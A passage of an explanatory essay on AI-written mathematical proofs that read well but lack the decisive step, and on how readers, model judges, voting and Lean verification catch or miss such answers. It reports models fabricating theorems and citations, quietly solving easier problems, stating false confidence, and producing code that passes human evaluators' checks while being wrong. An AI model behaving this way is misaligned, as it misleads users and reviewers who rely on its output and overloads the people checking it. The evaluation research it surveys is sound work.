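If the model is right 5% of the time and the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 1, the expected score from answering, G, is −0.9, and training pushes the probability of answering, a, towards zero. If a falls to 1% and the model then becomes able to solve 80% of the problems, G rises to 0.6. Answering would now improve the score, but the training signal is about 25 times weaker than it would be at a = 50%. If training compares eight attempts at each problem, all eight abstain 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from comparing them because they all score zero.

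*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a repair for collapse in this kind of training. According to its full title, abstention can also disable the "KL anchor", which normally keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour during training.

Even when abstention reduces wrong answers, it also loses some right ones. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, which used a consistency check instead of training, GPT-5 gave about 30 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and seven fewer right ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 19 and ten. Abstaining therefore raises the score only if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above about 0.23 for GPT-5 and 0.53 for Gemini. The check also can't catch an error that the model makes both times, such as the repeated misreadings that Mehta found in software repairs.

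On open research problems, the right penalty may be much lower. OpenAI's internal model produced published results for about 9% of the problems it received. If every problem had the same 9% chance of success, a model following the rule with λ = 1 would have abstained on all of them. Answering would have been worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong proof was less than about a tenth of the value of a right one. That may be true for a company with automatic checks, but it is unlikely for a mathematician who has to read ten long proofs to find one that works.

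Abstaining completely can also waste partial progress. On Problem 4 of the June test, First Proof rejected both ProofCouncil's clearly labeled partial result and Momus's invalid proof. Training on such grades would reward a model no more for a labeled partial result than for an invalid proof.

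## Why do readers miss that an answer is empty?

An empty answer often lacks substance only at the decisive step, which is the one readers are least able to check. The rest may be correct, detailed and well organised, so a reader who checks most of the lines and finds nothing wrong can easily accept the whole answer.

### Detail in the easy parts

GPT-5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 8 in First Proof's June test is a clear example of an empty answer that reads well. The problem concerns matroids, which are abstract models of dependence between objects, and asks whether a way of reversing the order of one collection extends to a larger one. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the referees found the writing "generally lucid and readable". The solution covered easy material at length but gave the most crucial step only one vague paragraph. That paragraph appealed to standard arguments, which aren't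 sufficient, and cited several important works in the field that have no bearing on the claim. A reader who recognised the titles might have found the citations reassuring.

ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem had a gap that was even harder to see. It presented a key statement as a known fact and cited two works for it, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the statement is probably true, but they spent a lot of time looking for a proof and agreed that finding one would take substantial work. A reader who tested the statement on examples would probably have found nothing wrong, because the fault was the missing proof.

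GPT-5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 4 included a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The model attributed this theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such statement. The rest of the solution, as one referee put it, trivially deduced "the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated". All three referees, who knew the field, noticed this. Other readers would have had to open Guth's paper to find out, and an exact proposition number makes that seem unnecessary.

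The prompt, which OpenAI supplied, may have encouraged this. It required complete proofs or careful citations for every intermediate statement, with instructions not to return until the model had a complete proof. A model with no proof of a statement could meet the first requirement only with a citation. Referees marked citations as wrong, irrelevant or invented in at least 12 of the 39 solutions. Three of those 12 still passed because their mathematics was sound, so a bad citation doesn't prove that an answer is empty.

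Uneven detail doesn't prove that an answer is empty either, because models seem to write this way whether or not they have solved the problem. All four systems solved Problem 7, but the referees found that each explained standard facts at more length than a specialist needs and left out some less standard arguments. One correct solution to Problem 9 justified a step with the elementary identity (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

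Human authors usually write the most about the steps they found hardest, so an experienced reader can use the amount of detail to judge where the difficulty lies. In a model's proof, the amount of detail is misleading. Momus's solution to Problem 6 split the proof into cases and solved an easy one. The referees found no mathematical error until the end, where an unjustified claim completed the proof.

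Mohammed Abouzaid said of First Proof's first batch that nobody who understood the terms would make such mistakes, and his remark fits errors of this kind. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto compared the models with students, who "make errors, but they're definitely not trying to make errors", as Scientific American quotes him. He called the models "not very honest". A stuck student, by contrast, usually writes something that looks stuck, so a teacher can see where to ask a question. Litt estimated that the models had together solved perhaps eight of the batch's ten problems, and had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

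### Good writing as a sign of good work

Readers who can't check every step often judge the work by its writing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging work this way is still reliable, using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mathematics, physics, computer science and other fields), and the rest came from bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

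To find papers written with a model's help, researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They counted a later abstract as model-assisted if its words looked more like the rewritten set. After an author's first such paper, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, compared with similar authors who showed no sign of using a model.

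The measure of writing was complexity, which isn't quite the same as polish. Kusumegi and colleagues used the Flesch Reading Ease score with its sign reversed. The standard formula is

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 60. Text with 30 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 24, so it counts as more complex. The researchers checked whether each of more than 250,000 preprints written since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, and used this as a rough measure of quality.

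More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of a model's help, but a lower chance among model-assisted papers. This reversal appeared in all three collections, even though model-assisted papers were more complex on average. It also appeared in a separate set of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, where the researchers used referees' scores instead of publication. Other writing features, such as promotional language, followed the same pattern.

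The study doesn't show that using a model made any paper worse. Researchers with weaker results may have left more of the writing to a model, or referees may have recognised the style and disliked it. The method also misses authors who heavily edited a model's text, and the models of that period were much weaker than today's. But a reader choosing between papers can use the correlation without knowing its cause. Complex academic prose used to be weak evidence of careful work, and in model-assisted papers that relationship had reversed.

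Judging papers by their prose was also unfair to people who did good research but wrote poor English. After they started using models, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output on bioRxiv by 89%, compared with 40% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Some of the new fluent papers therefore contain good work that poor English would previously have made look worse.

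In First Proof's June test, the quality of the writing could mislead readers about whether a solution was correct. The clearly written solution to Problem 8 lacked its crucial step. Moonshot's solution to Problem 6 was essentially flawless, but one referee warned that its technical arguments were so tangled and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

### How much is a reader's approval worth?

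Even a fairly careful reader can accept more wrong answers than right ones if most of the answers are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are right, and a reader accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The reader then accepts 95 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so only about 35% of the accepted answers are right.

In general, if a share q of the answers is right, and the reader accepts a share s of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then

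share of accepted answers that are right = qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)

Here f is the false acceptance rate, and on hard problems it matters far more than s. A reader who recognised every right answer but still accepted 20% of the wrong ones would raise the share of accepted answers that are right only from 35% to 36%. A reader who accepted 2% of the wrong answers would let through 18 instead of 180, and the share would rise to 84%. To reach 95%, a reader would have to accept less than 0.6% of the wrong answers.

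Few readers are that strict. In the experiments that rewarded a model for human approval, evaluators accepted 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs. At that rate, if 10% of answers were right and readers still accepted 95% of those, only 18% of the accepted answers would be right.

Readers trained on human papers have had little reason to be so strict. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports an automated search for counterexamples in 656 arXiv papers posted before August 2026. About 6% had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking. If the other 94% are sound, almost 99% of the papers accepted by the reader who accepts 20% of wrong papers are right. The search may have missed errors, but even if the true error rate were twice as high, the figure would be 97%. The same person, reading with the same care, is right about 99% of the time with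 one pile of papers and 35% of the time with the other, and would not discover the problem from reading the first pile.

A second reader helps less than one might expect, because the features that mislead one reader are likely to mislead another. If the two readers' mistakes were independent, and the second read only what the first had accepted, about 90 right and 36 wrong answers would remain, so 71% would be right. Suppose instead that 90 of the 900 wrong answers would fool anybody, and each of the others has a one in nine chance of fooling any given reader. The first reader again accepts 180 wrong answers, but the second accepts 100 of those, and only 47% of the final selection is right. An invented theorem with a precise reference could fool both readers unless one of them looks it up.

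### Cheap to write and slow to check

Looking things up takes time, and checking a solution now takes far more resources than writing one. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro wrote its ten First Proof solutions for $117. Thirty referees graded 39 solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting. If all of them attended both days, each solution took an average of about a day and a half of a specialist's time. By October, according to First Proof, ten solutions from GPT-6 Astra cost $36. Thirty reviewers again met for two days and graded at most 50 solutions, so each solution still took more than a day of a specialist's time on average.

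Let w be the cost of writing an answer and c the cost of checking it. If people check every answer and a share q is right, each right answer costs

(w + c) / q

Specialists would need 15 days to find each right answer if one answer in ten is right and each check takes a day and a half, as in First Proof. Making the answers free to write would save less than $40 per right answer. Only a higher success rate or faster checking would lower the total cost by much.

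Cheap writing can also lower the share of submitted answers that are right, because the writer doesn't pay for the checking. When a proof took a month to write, its author had a good reason to check it before submitting it. Suppose an answer costs w to write, has a probability q of being right, and is worth B to the writer if accepted. Submitting it is worthwhile whenever qB is greater than w. If B is $1,000 and w is $4, that includes any answer with more than a 0.4% chance of being right. Near that threshold, someone else has to check about 250 answers to find a right one.

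In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that this imbalance will harm mathematics even if many of the proofs are correct. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read it, criticise it, simplify it and use it. They now call OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts "industrial pollution". In their view, OpenAI is asking mathematicians to abandon their own research and sort through its output without pay. They also argue that a proof nobody can learn from has almost no value, even if it is correct, because the main use of a proof is to give other people ideas.

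*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) defends part of the older argument, which has sometimes looked outdated because computers now routinely check long proofs. It reads De Millo, Lipton and Perlis as claiming only that readers are what make mathematics trustworthy, never that mechanical checking fails. The new difficulty is that the number of checked claims is no longer limited by the number of people willing to produce them.

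Several mathematicians who looked at the October results took a very different view of their value. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that the result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function had seemed "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his own techniques in the solutions to two almost unrelated problems. The technique, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. He calls the solutions "deeply creative".

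Sauer's reaction is evidence against the claim that there is nothing to learn from such proofs. DeMillo and Lipton describe them as unreadable mazes, but within two days of the release, Sauer, a specialist, had recognised an idea in two of them and seen that it reached further than he had known. He was unusually well placed to recognise it, because the idea was partly his. A graduate student, the reader DeMillo and Lipton have in mind, might have learned much less from the same pages.

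The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also defends the results. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work, and Aaronson mocks the complaint by imagining G. H. Hardy making it to Ramanujan. Hardy, however, had one correspondent to deal with and chose to read what he sent. Aaronson's argument depends on people understanding the papers, which is why he wants to keep human understanding central.

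Some results are useful before anyone understands their proofs in depth. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. If one of these is correct, people can stop trying to prove the statement it refutes. DeMillo and Lipton undervalue this kind of knowledge when they compare a machine's solution to computing the trillionth digit of π.

Their argument about attention is stronger. Henry Wilton, whose reaction appears in the same collection as Sauer's, cares about more than a dozen of the problems that OpenAI listed. After a quick look, the write-ups seemed to him to "vary wildly in quality", and he expects that checking and digesting them all will take months. Mathematicians can't easily ignore proofs of conjectures on which they have spent years, as they could ignore 722 worthless manuscripts, so better results require more reading. Wilton also objects that OpenAI hadn't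 disclosed its failure rates, which readers would need in order to estimate q.

### Making weak submissions cost more

DeMillo and Lipton propose that an AI company choose one theorem and present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts. The company would have to send someone who could explain the result, defend its definitions and answer the audience's questions. If the proof were wrong, the company's reputation would suffer.

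That would change the calculation for the person submitting. If a wrong answer costs its author an amount r in reputation, submitting pays only when

qB > w + (1 − q)r

With the earlier figures, if an author loses just $100 worth of reputation for being wrong, the lowest worthwhile chance of being right rises from 0.4% to about 9%. Examiners use the same kind of penalty for models' wrong answers. It works only if somebody discovers the error, and audience questions are more likely to reveal that a speaker doesn't understand a proof than that a lemma on page 40 is false.

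STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted rules for 2027 that work similarly. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and list their authors, and each must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

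A video takes little extra effort for an author who understands the paper and much more for one who doesn't, so it mainly discourages the second group. It also gives reviewers something to judge besides the text. But an author can understand an argument and still be wrong, and a language model can write a good script for the video. Despite these rules, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the 800 or so that earlier editions drew, though there might have been more without the rules.

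The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, faced the same problem earlier. They paid rewards for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the reports written with AI were often long, polite and well formatted, but the flaws didn't exist. Each report typically occupied three or four members of a small security team for half an hour or more. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg wrote that more than 15% of reports had described real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. If three people spend half an hour on each report, the work needed to find one real vulnerability rises from about ten hours to at least 30.

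Similar tools also found real faults in curl. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg described a long list of possible problems that the security researcher Joshua Rogers had found with AI-assisted tools. The list led to about 50 fixes, mostly for small mistakes rather than security holes. A rule against AI-written reports would have kept out Rogers's list along with the empty reports.

Instead, the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. That lowers B in the inequality above, so a report with almost no chance of being right is no longer worth sending for the money. By April, Stenberg said there were fewer empty reports, but so many good ones that he was spending hours a day on them.

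## Can models sort their own good answers from the bad ones?

Models can sort their own good answers from the bad ones better than chance, but they do this least well on hard problems, where a model often makes the same mistake every time. Developers mainly use three kinds of evidence: whether separate attempts agree, how much confidence a model states, and which errors a model reports when judging a finished answer.

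### Agreement between attempts

In majority voting, software runs a model several times on the same question and returns the most common final answer. If a model is right in 40% of attempts and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins almost every large vote. If it is right in 30% of attempts but gives one particular wrong answer in 50%, that answer wins instead, and a single attempt would have been better.

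To count votes, the software has to know which answers are the same. Suppose five of ten attempts answer "Pasek and Paul", four answer "Pasek & Paul" and one names somebody else. Counted as text, the leading answer has only 50% of the votes. Some methods therefore group answers by meaning, typically by having a model decide whether each of two answers implies the other. They then measure how spread out the groups are with the entropy

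H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of attempts in group i. Grouping lowers the entropy of these ten answers from 1.36 to 0.47, so the model no longer looks uncertain about something it answered consistently.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching through several documents. Depending on the model, answers were right 82% to 87% of the time when the ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% of the time when they used four or more. Much of this gap arose because easy questions produce both consistent behaviour and right answers. After an adjustment for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy remained for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

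On the 36 hardest questions, consistent results were often wrong. Automatic marking counted 52 of 61 consistent results as wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were right answers in a slightly different form, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne". That leaves about 36 of the 61, or about 60%, that were consistently wrong. A high failure rate was expected, because Mehta defined the hard questions as those the models usually failed. With more lenient marking, consistent results on these questions were somewhat more accurate than inconsistent ones.

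Voting among three attempts raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because it can't correct a mistake that most attempts share. Answering only when all three attempts agreed raised accuracy more. GPT-5 was right 79.6% of the time on a single attempt and 88.1% when all three agreed, which happened on 55% of questions. Per 100 questions, this filter removed about 14 wrong answers but also 31 right ones.

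Studies of small or older models show that voting can fail on harder questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two families of small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting made a right answer less likely on 57% of the questions for one family and 66% for the other. Choosing the best number of attempts to count on each question would have added at least 14 points to single-attempt accuracy, but agreement between attempts did not help in choosing that number. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), even in the fifth of cases with the most agreement, the most common answer was right only 42% to 83% of the time.

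Giving more weight to confident attempts doesn't solve the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared seven such methods with plain voting on eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was reliably better than plain voting. The weights rarely changed the answer, and when they did, the new answer was right 56% of the time.

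None of this carries over easily to proofs. If the task is to prove that S(n) is bounded, every supposed proof ends with that conclusion, so the attempts agree whether or not any of them is valid. Grouping the arguments by meaning would only show that several attempts used the same idea, and they may all have the same gap.

### Stated confidence

A model can also state a probability that its answer is right. This number is useful as a filter only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is a different requirement from calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its overall accuracy. If the model is right on 60 of 100 questions and states 60% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 60 answers are right.

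The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In Mehta's study, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55 for three models, and agreement between attempts had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74.

In other tests, stated confidence was a better guide to correctness, especially when the model stated it after working on the problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.50 for confidence stated before solving and 0.79 afterwards. The improvement was smaller for factual recall. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), four reasoning models could withdraw their answers. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, they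 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

The strongest models still give many wrong answers with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six developers on questions that required research. Of 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 were at 80% or more and only 15 were below 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost all its answers, so a user could hardly set a threshold that would separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Claude Fable 5's confidence levels varied more.

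In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and Fowl (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It gave each one a probability and then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. A program checked every proof. The model solved far fewer than its probabilities implied, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to solve. A mathematician could use such a ranking to decide which proofs to read first, but shouldn't accept a proof because the model gave the conjecture a 90% chance.

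### Models as judges of proofs

A model that judges a proof needs a rule for which gaps matter, since every published proof leaves something out. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt used for this, which defines a gap as critical if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill it in by standard methods. The judge must quote the passage, explain why it fails and show how the failure affects the conclusion. It must ignore typos, routine algebra and well-known theorems cited without proof.

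The prompt covers most kinds of empty answer, including circular reasoning, missing cases, unjustified generalisation and proofs of something other than what the question asked. But under its rules, a judge could defend either accepting or rejecting the invented answer that bounds S(n) by appeal to "a standard argument". The gap isn't critical, because a competent reader could supply that argument. Yet the judge must also reject an answer that lacks the central justification the task required, and the missing argument was the whole task.

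The method of Nie and colleagues separates finding possible errors from assessing whether they matter. It splits a solution into halves and then quarters, and a model checks the whole and each part for errors, always with the full solution as context. The same model then independently classifies each proposed error 16 times as imaginary, minor or substantial. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" classifications for any one error. The method rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold.

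The researchers set the threshold so that the judge rejected at most 5% of valid solutions, because valid solutions to research problems are rare and discarding one is a serious loss. The table compares the resulting false acceptance rates with those of a simpler method, in which the model reads the whole solution 16 times and votes.

| Solutions judged | Judge model | Voting on whole solutions | Proposing and checking errors | Same, with a trained checker |
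|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Putnam competition | GPT-5 mini | 42% | 17% | not tested |
| Hard2Verify, other competition problems | gpt-oss-120b | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| Hard2Verify, other competition problems | GPT-5 mini | 17% | 14% | not tested |
| First Proof, research problems | gpt-oss-120b | 64% | 42% | 38% |
| First Proof, research problems | GPT-5 mini | 57% | 40% | not tested |

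Judging a specific objection seems easier than judging a whole proof. On the First Proof solutions, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 for separating valid from invalid solutions and 0.90 for separating substantial errors from minor or imaginary ones. Raising the number of votes on each whole solution from 16 to 64 left the rejection rate for invalid ones at 35.6%, because extra votes give a more precise estimate of how likely the judge is to accept a proof but don't change that likelihood.

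Even the better method accepts about two in five invalid solutions to research problems. If one proof in ten is valid, only about 20% of the proofs it accepts are valid, compared with 14% for voting. The researchers deliberately used weak judges to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, so stronger models would probably do better on the same proofs. But they also chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they measured the result, which inflates the results for all the methods. In a separate test on Putnam problems, they set the threshold using other valid solutions. The new method then accepted 13 of 58 invalid solutions, while voting accepted all 58. The new method also rejected two of 50 valid solutions.

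Human judges also made mistakes on these proofs. Nie and colleagues re-examined the 42 Hard2Verify solutions that experts had marked correct at every step and found that five were invalid, including one that relied on a theorem that doesn't exist.

With stronger models as judges, the method found mathematical mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the researchers gave it, and human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions held after corrections. In a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, the method also found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of review by other leading models had missed. If another reviewer of the same kind had found no mistakes, that would therefore have added little assurance that the paper was correct.

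A model's agreement with its own verdicts isn't a sign of quality either. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write something to a specification and then judge whether it met that specification. A model was inconsistent if, for example, it rewrote a multiple-choice question to make "none of the above" correct and then didn't choose that option. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of a set of physician-confirmed medical errors, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on medical questions.

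The comparison covers only ten models and doesn't show that consistency causes errors. Within a single model, agreement on a medical concept didn't predict whether the model would make mistakes about it. But a harness that lets a model approve its own work relies on that kind of prediction.

### How ProofCouncil selects a proof

ProofCouncil, the harness in which one copy of a model writes proofs and another criticises them, addresses some of these weaknesses by changing what the critic has seen when it judges a proof. Schmitt and colleagues describe the version that First Proof tested in June. The "author", GPT-5.5 Pro with web search and code execution, writes a proof and keeps notes on ideas and dead ends. The "critic" then checks the proof paragraph by paragraph, remembering earlier rounds until a fresh copy replaces it. Before revising, the author can ask a council of three models, which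 suggest new approaches without seeing one another's replies. The author can also give a calculation or literature search to a separate agent.

After the critic accepts a proof, a fresh critic reads it without the author's commentary on the draft and makes the final decision. The author must also have marked the proof as ready. Otherwise the cycle continues until the harness runs out of rounds, time or money.

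On Problem 10, the critic that retained the discussion accepted the proof in seven different rounds, but a fresh critic rejected it every time. The human referees also found the proof incomplete. A critic may be too ready to accept a proof after receiving a repair it requested.

The critics were wrong about two other problems. On Problem 3, they rejected every version of the proof, although the referees passed the final one. If ProofCouncil had submitted only proofs its critics accepted, it would have left out a correct and partly new result. On Problem 8, a critic accepted the proof even though the works it cited did not support its key statement.

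Schmitt and colleagues later gave the Problem 8 proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again. The model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After reading the human solution, it changed its verdict to major revisions, and after reading the referees' reports, it agreed that the central claim was unproved. It judged the gap more accurately once it had a known solution to compare with, which an open problem doesn't have.

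The critic also works from the author's reading of the question, so it is unlikely to catch a mistake in that reading. The author is prompted not to "silently solve a different problem", but two of the 21 outputs that researchers reviewed solved an easier one. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that catching this error takes an expert who knows the question's intended meaning.

### What the extra money bought

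In October, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten First Proof problems at a cost of $1,888. First Proof spent $36 running GPT-6 Astra alone, which solved seven. ProofCouncil therefore cost about $210 per solved problem, compared with $5 for Astra, and each of the two additional solutions cost about $926. A mathematician who has spent months on a problem might be happy to pay that. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the critics, because First Proof lists four other models in ProofCouncil, including the more expensive Astra Pro.

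Spending more doesn't guarantee better results. In June, Moonshot cost nearly $4,800, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, while GPT-5.5 Pro alone cost $117 and got passing grades on the same five problems. Jiang and colleagues report that in October the harness MerLean solved four problems, while Astra, the main model it used, solved seven alone. Each system had only one run, so some of that difference may be luck.

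Siege, the system that left some problems unanswered, only partly separated its good answers from its bad ones. It submitted solutions to five of the ten problems, and three solutions were correct.

### More attempts bring more bad candidates

For the price of ProofCouncil's October run, First Proof could have run Astra on all ten problems 52 times. If Astra had a 2% chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt, 52 attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one correct proof. But on average only about one of the 52 proofs would be correct, and somebody or something would have to pick it out.

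If a checker accepted 95% of correct proofs and 42% of bad ones, like the weaker judge on research problems, only about 4% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. If it accepted 1% of bad proofs instead, about 66% would be correct. More attempts by the model make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't change the chance that an accepted proof is correct.

Revision can make matters worse. When an author model rewrites a proof until the critic has no more objections, it may fix the errors or only leave errors that the critic doesn't notice. The training experiments with human evaluators similarly produced wrong programs that passed all the evaluators' tests. ProofCouncil's separate agent for calculations provides some protection, because it tested specific claims and several times found counterexamples, which disprove a claim however convincing the critic finds the proof.

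### Reviewing published papers

Searching for counterexamples also works on papers written by people. For the study of 656 arXiv papers mentioned earlier, Tim Gehrunger and colleagues at MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol extract each paper's main theorems and look for explicit counterexamples. They then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. Besides the 6% of papers with major errors, 30% had errors that were easy to fix. In another 28%, the meaning was clear but the theorem was false as literally stated, as Gehrunger's chart in Proofs and Prompts shows.

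Only two of 137 papers from August and September 2026 (1.5%) had major errors, while the earlier rate would have predicted about eight. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. But more of the recent papers are partly AI-written, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in such arguments. If that explains the drop, the check is becoming less informative. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

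A model can be useful as a reviewer even if its own proofs are unreliable, because a person can quickly check a specific objection. Verifying that a lemma fails for n = 2 takes a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five of them, and all five were real. One was in a proof from Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where a former student had already found the same problem.

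Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. A search for counterexamples also can't catch one important kind of empty answer, where the theorem is true but the proof lacks the decisive step, because there is no counterexample to find. The unsupported statement in ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 is probably true, so the search would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

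## What do computer-checked proofs and software tests guarantee?

A program that checks every step of a formal proof can catch gaps that a search for counterexamples misses. The check guarantees that the stated theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the theorem is the one people meant to prove, that anyone needed it, or that the prose proof published with it is sound.

### What Lean checks

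About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "A implies B" (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). A computer can check such a list mechanically. Lean's language is much richer than Hilbert's, but the principle is similar. A small program called the kernel checks the whole proof and accepts or rejects it.

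A Lean file still compiles when its author marks a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", so testers have to reject any proof that depends on one. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind and outside contributors. A solution counts as correct only if Lean's kernel accepts it with no "sorry" and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The maintainers also use tools that detect changes to a statement's meaning, and they inspect solutions by hand. The kernel could have bugs, and its developers have already fixed one exploitable bug, but mistakes in the statements are far more common.

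Suppose the student who wanted a bound on S(n) = 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² had asked for a formal proof of this statement:

There is a number c such that, for every n, S(n) ≤ c.

Lean would reject all five bad answers from the first section. But if the model wrote the formal statement as well as the proof, it might write this instead:

For every n, there is a number c such that S(n) ≤ c.

The second statement is trivial, because c can now change with n. The empty answer "S(n) ≤ n for all n" proves it with c = n, and Lean would accept that proof.

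### Erdős problem 728

The same thing can happen when people write the statement. Erdős problem 728 asks how large a + b − n can be for whole numbers a, b and n such that

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!

An early formal version in the Formal Conjectures collection asked whether, for all positive numbers ε and C, some a, b and n satisfy this condition along with

a > εn, b > εn and a + b − n > C log n.

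For ε below 1, we can set a = b = n. Then a + b − n = n, so both sides of the divisibility condition equal n! n!. The last inequality also holds for large enough n, because n is then larger than C log n. For larger ε, n = 1 and b = a + 1 work for any sufficiently large a.

The error was in the original wording, which left out the same conditions as the Lean code. The corrected version considers only small ε and adds an upper limit, so a + b − n must lie between C log n and C′ log n for any chosen C′ > C. The choice a = b = n now fails for large n, because a + b − n equals n, which is much larger than C′ log n.

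*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how AI systems came to solve the intended problem. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Harmonic's Aristotle system, based on an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem's wording on the Erdős Problems website was still vague. Participants in the site's forum decided that the proof settled one version of the problem but counted it as a partial result because Erdős might have meant something else.

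The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version that the forum had by then identified as the real problem. The model said that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. It shows that for any 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, infinitely many triples satisfy the divisibility condition along with

εn ≤ a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n and C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

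This version requires a substantial proof. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. It then has to show that the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). The number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when we add m to itself in base p. For example, adding 5 to itself in binary takes two carries, and C(10, 5) = 252 is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The main step is a counting argument showing that some m produces enough carries for every relevant prime at once.

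Lean could verify the proofs of both versions, but Barreto couldn't use it to determine which one answered the question. Members of the forum worked that out by discussing what Erdős had meant.

### How often are formal statements wrong?

Contributors to Formal Conjectures have corrected 291 statements that didn't express the intended mathematics.

| Source of the error | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
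| Misrepresenting the source | 140 | The formal statement leaves out a condition that the source gives |
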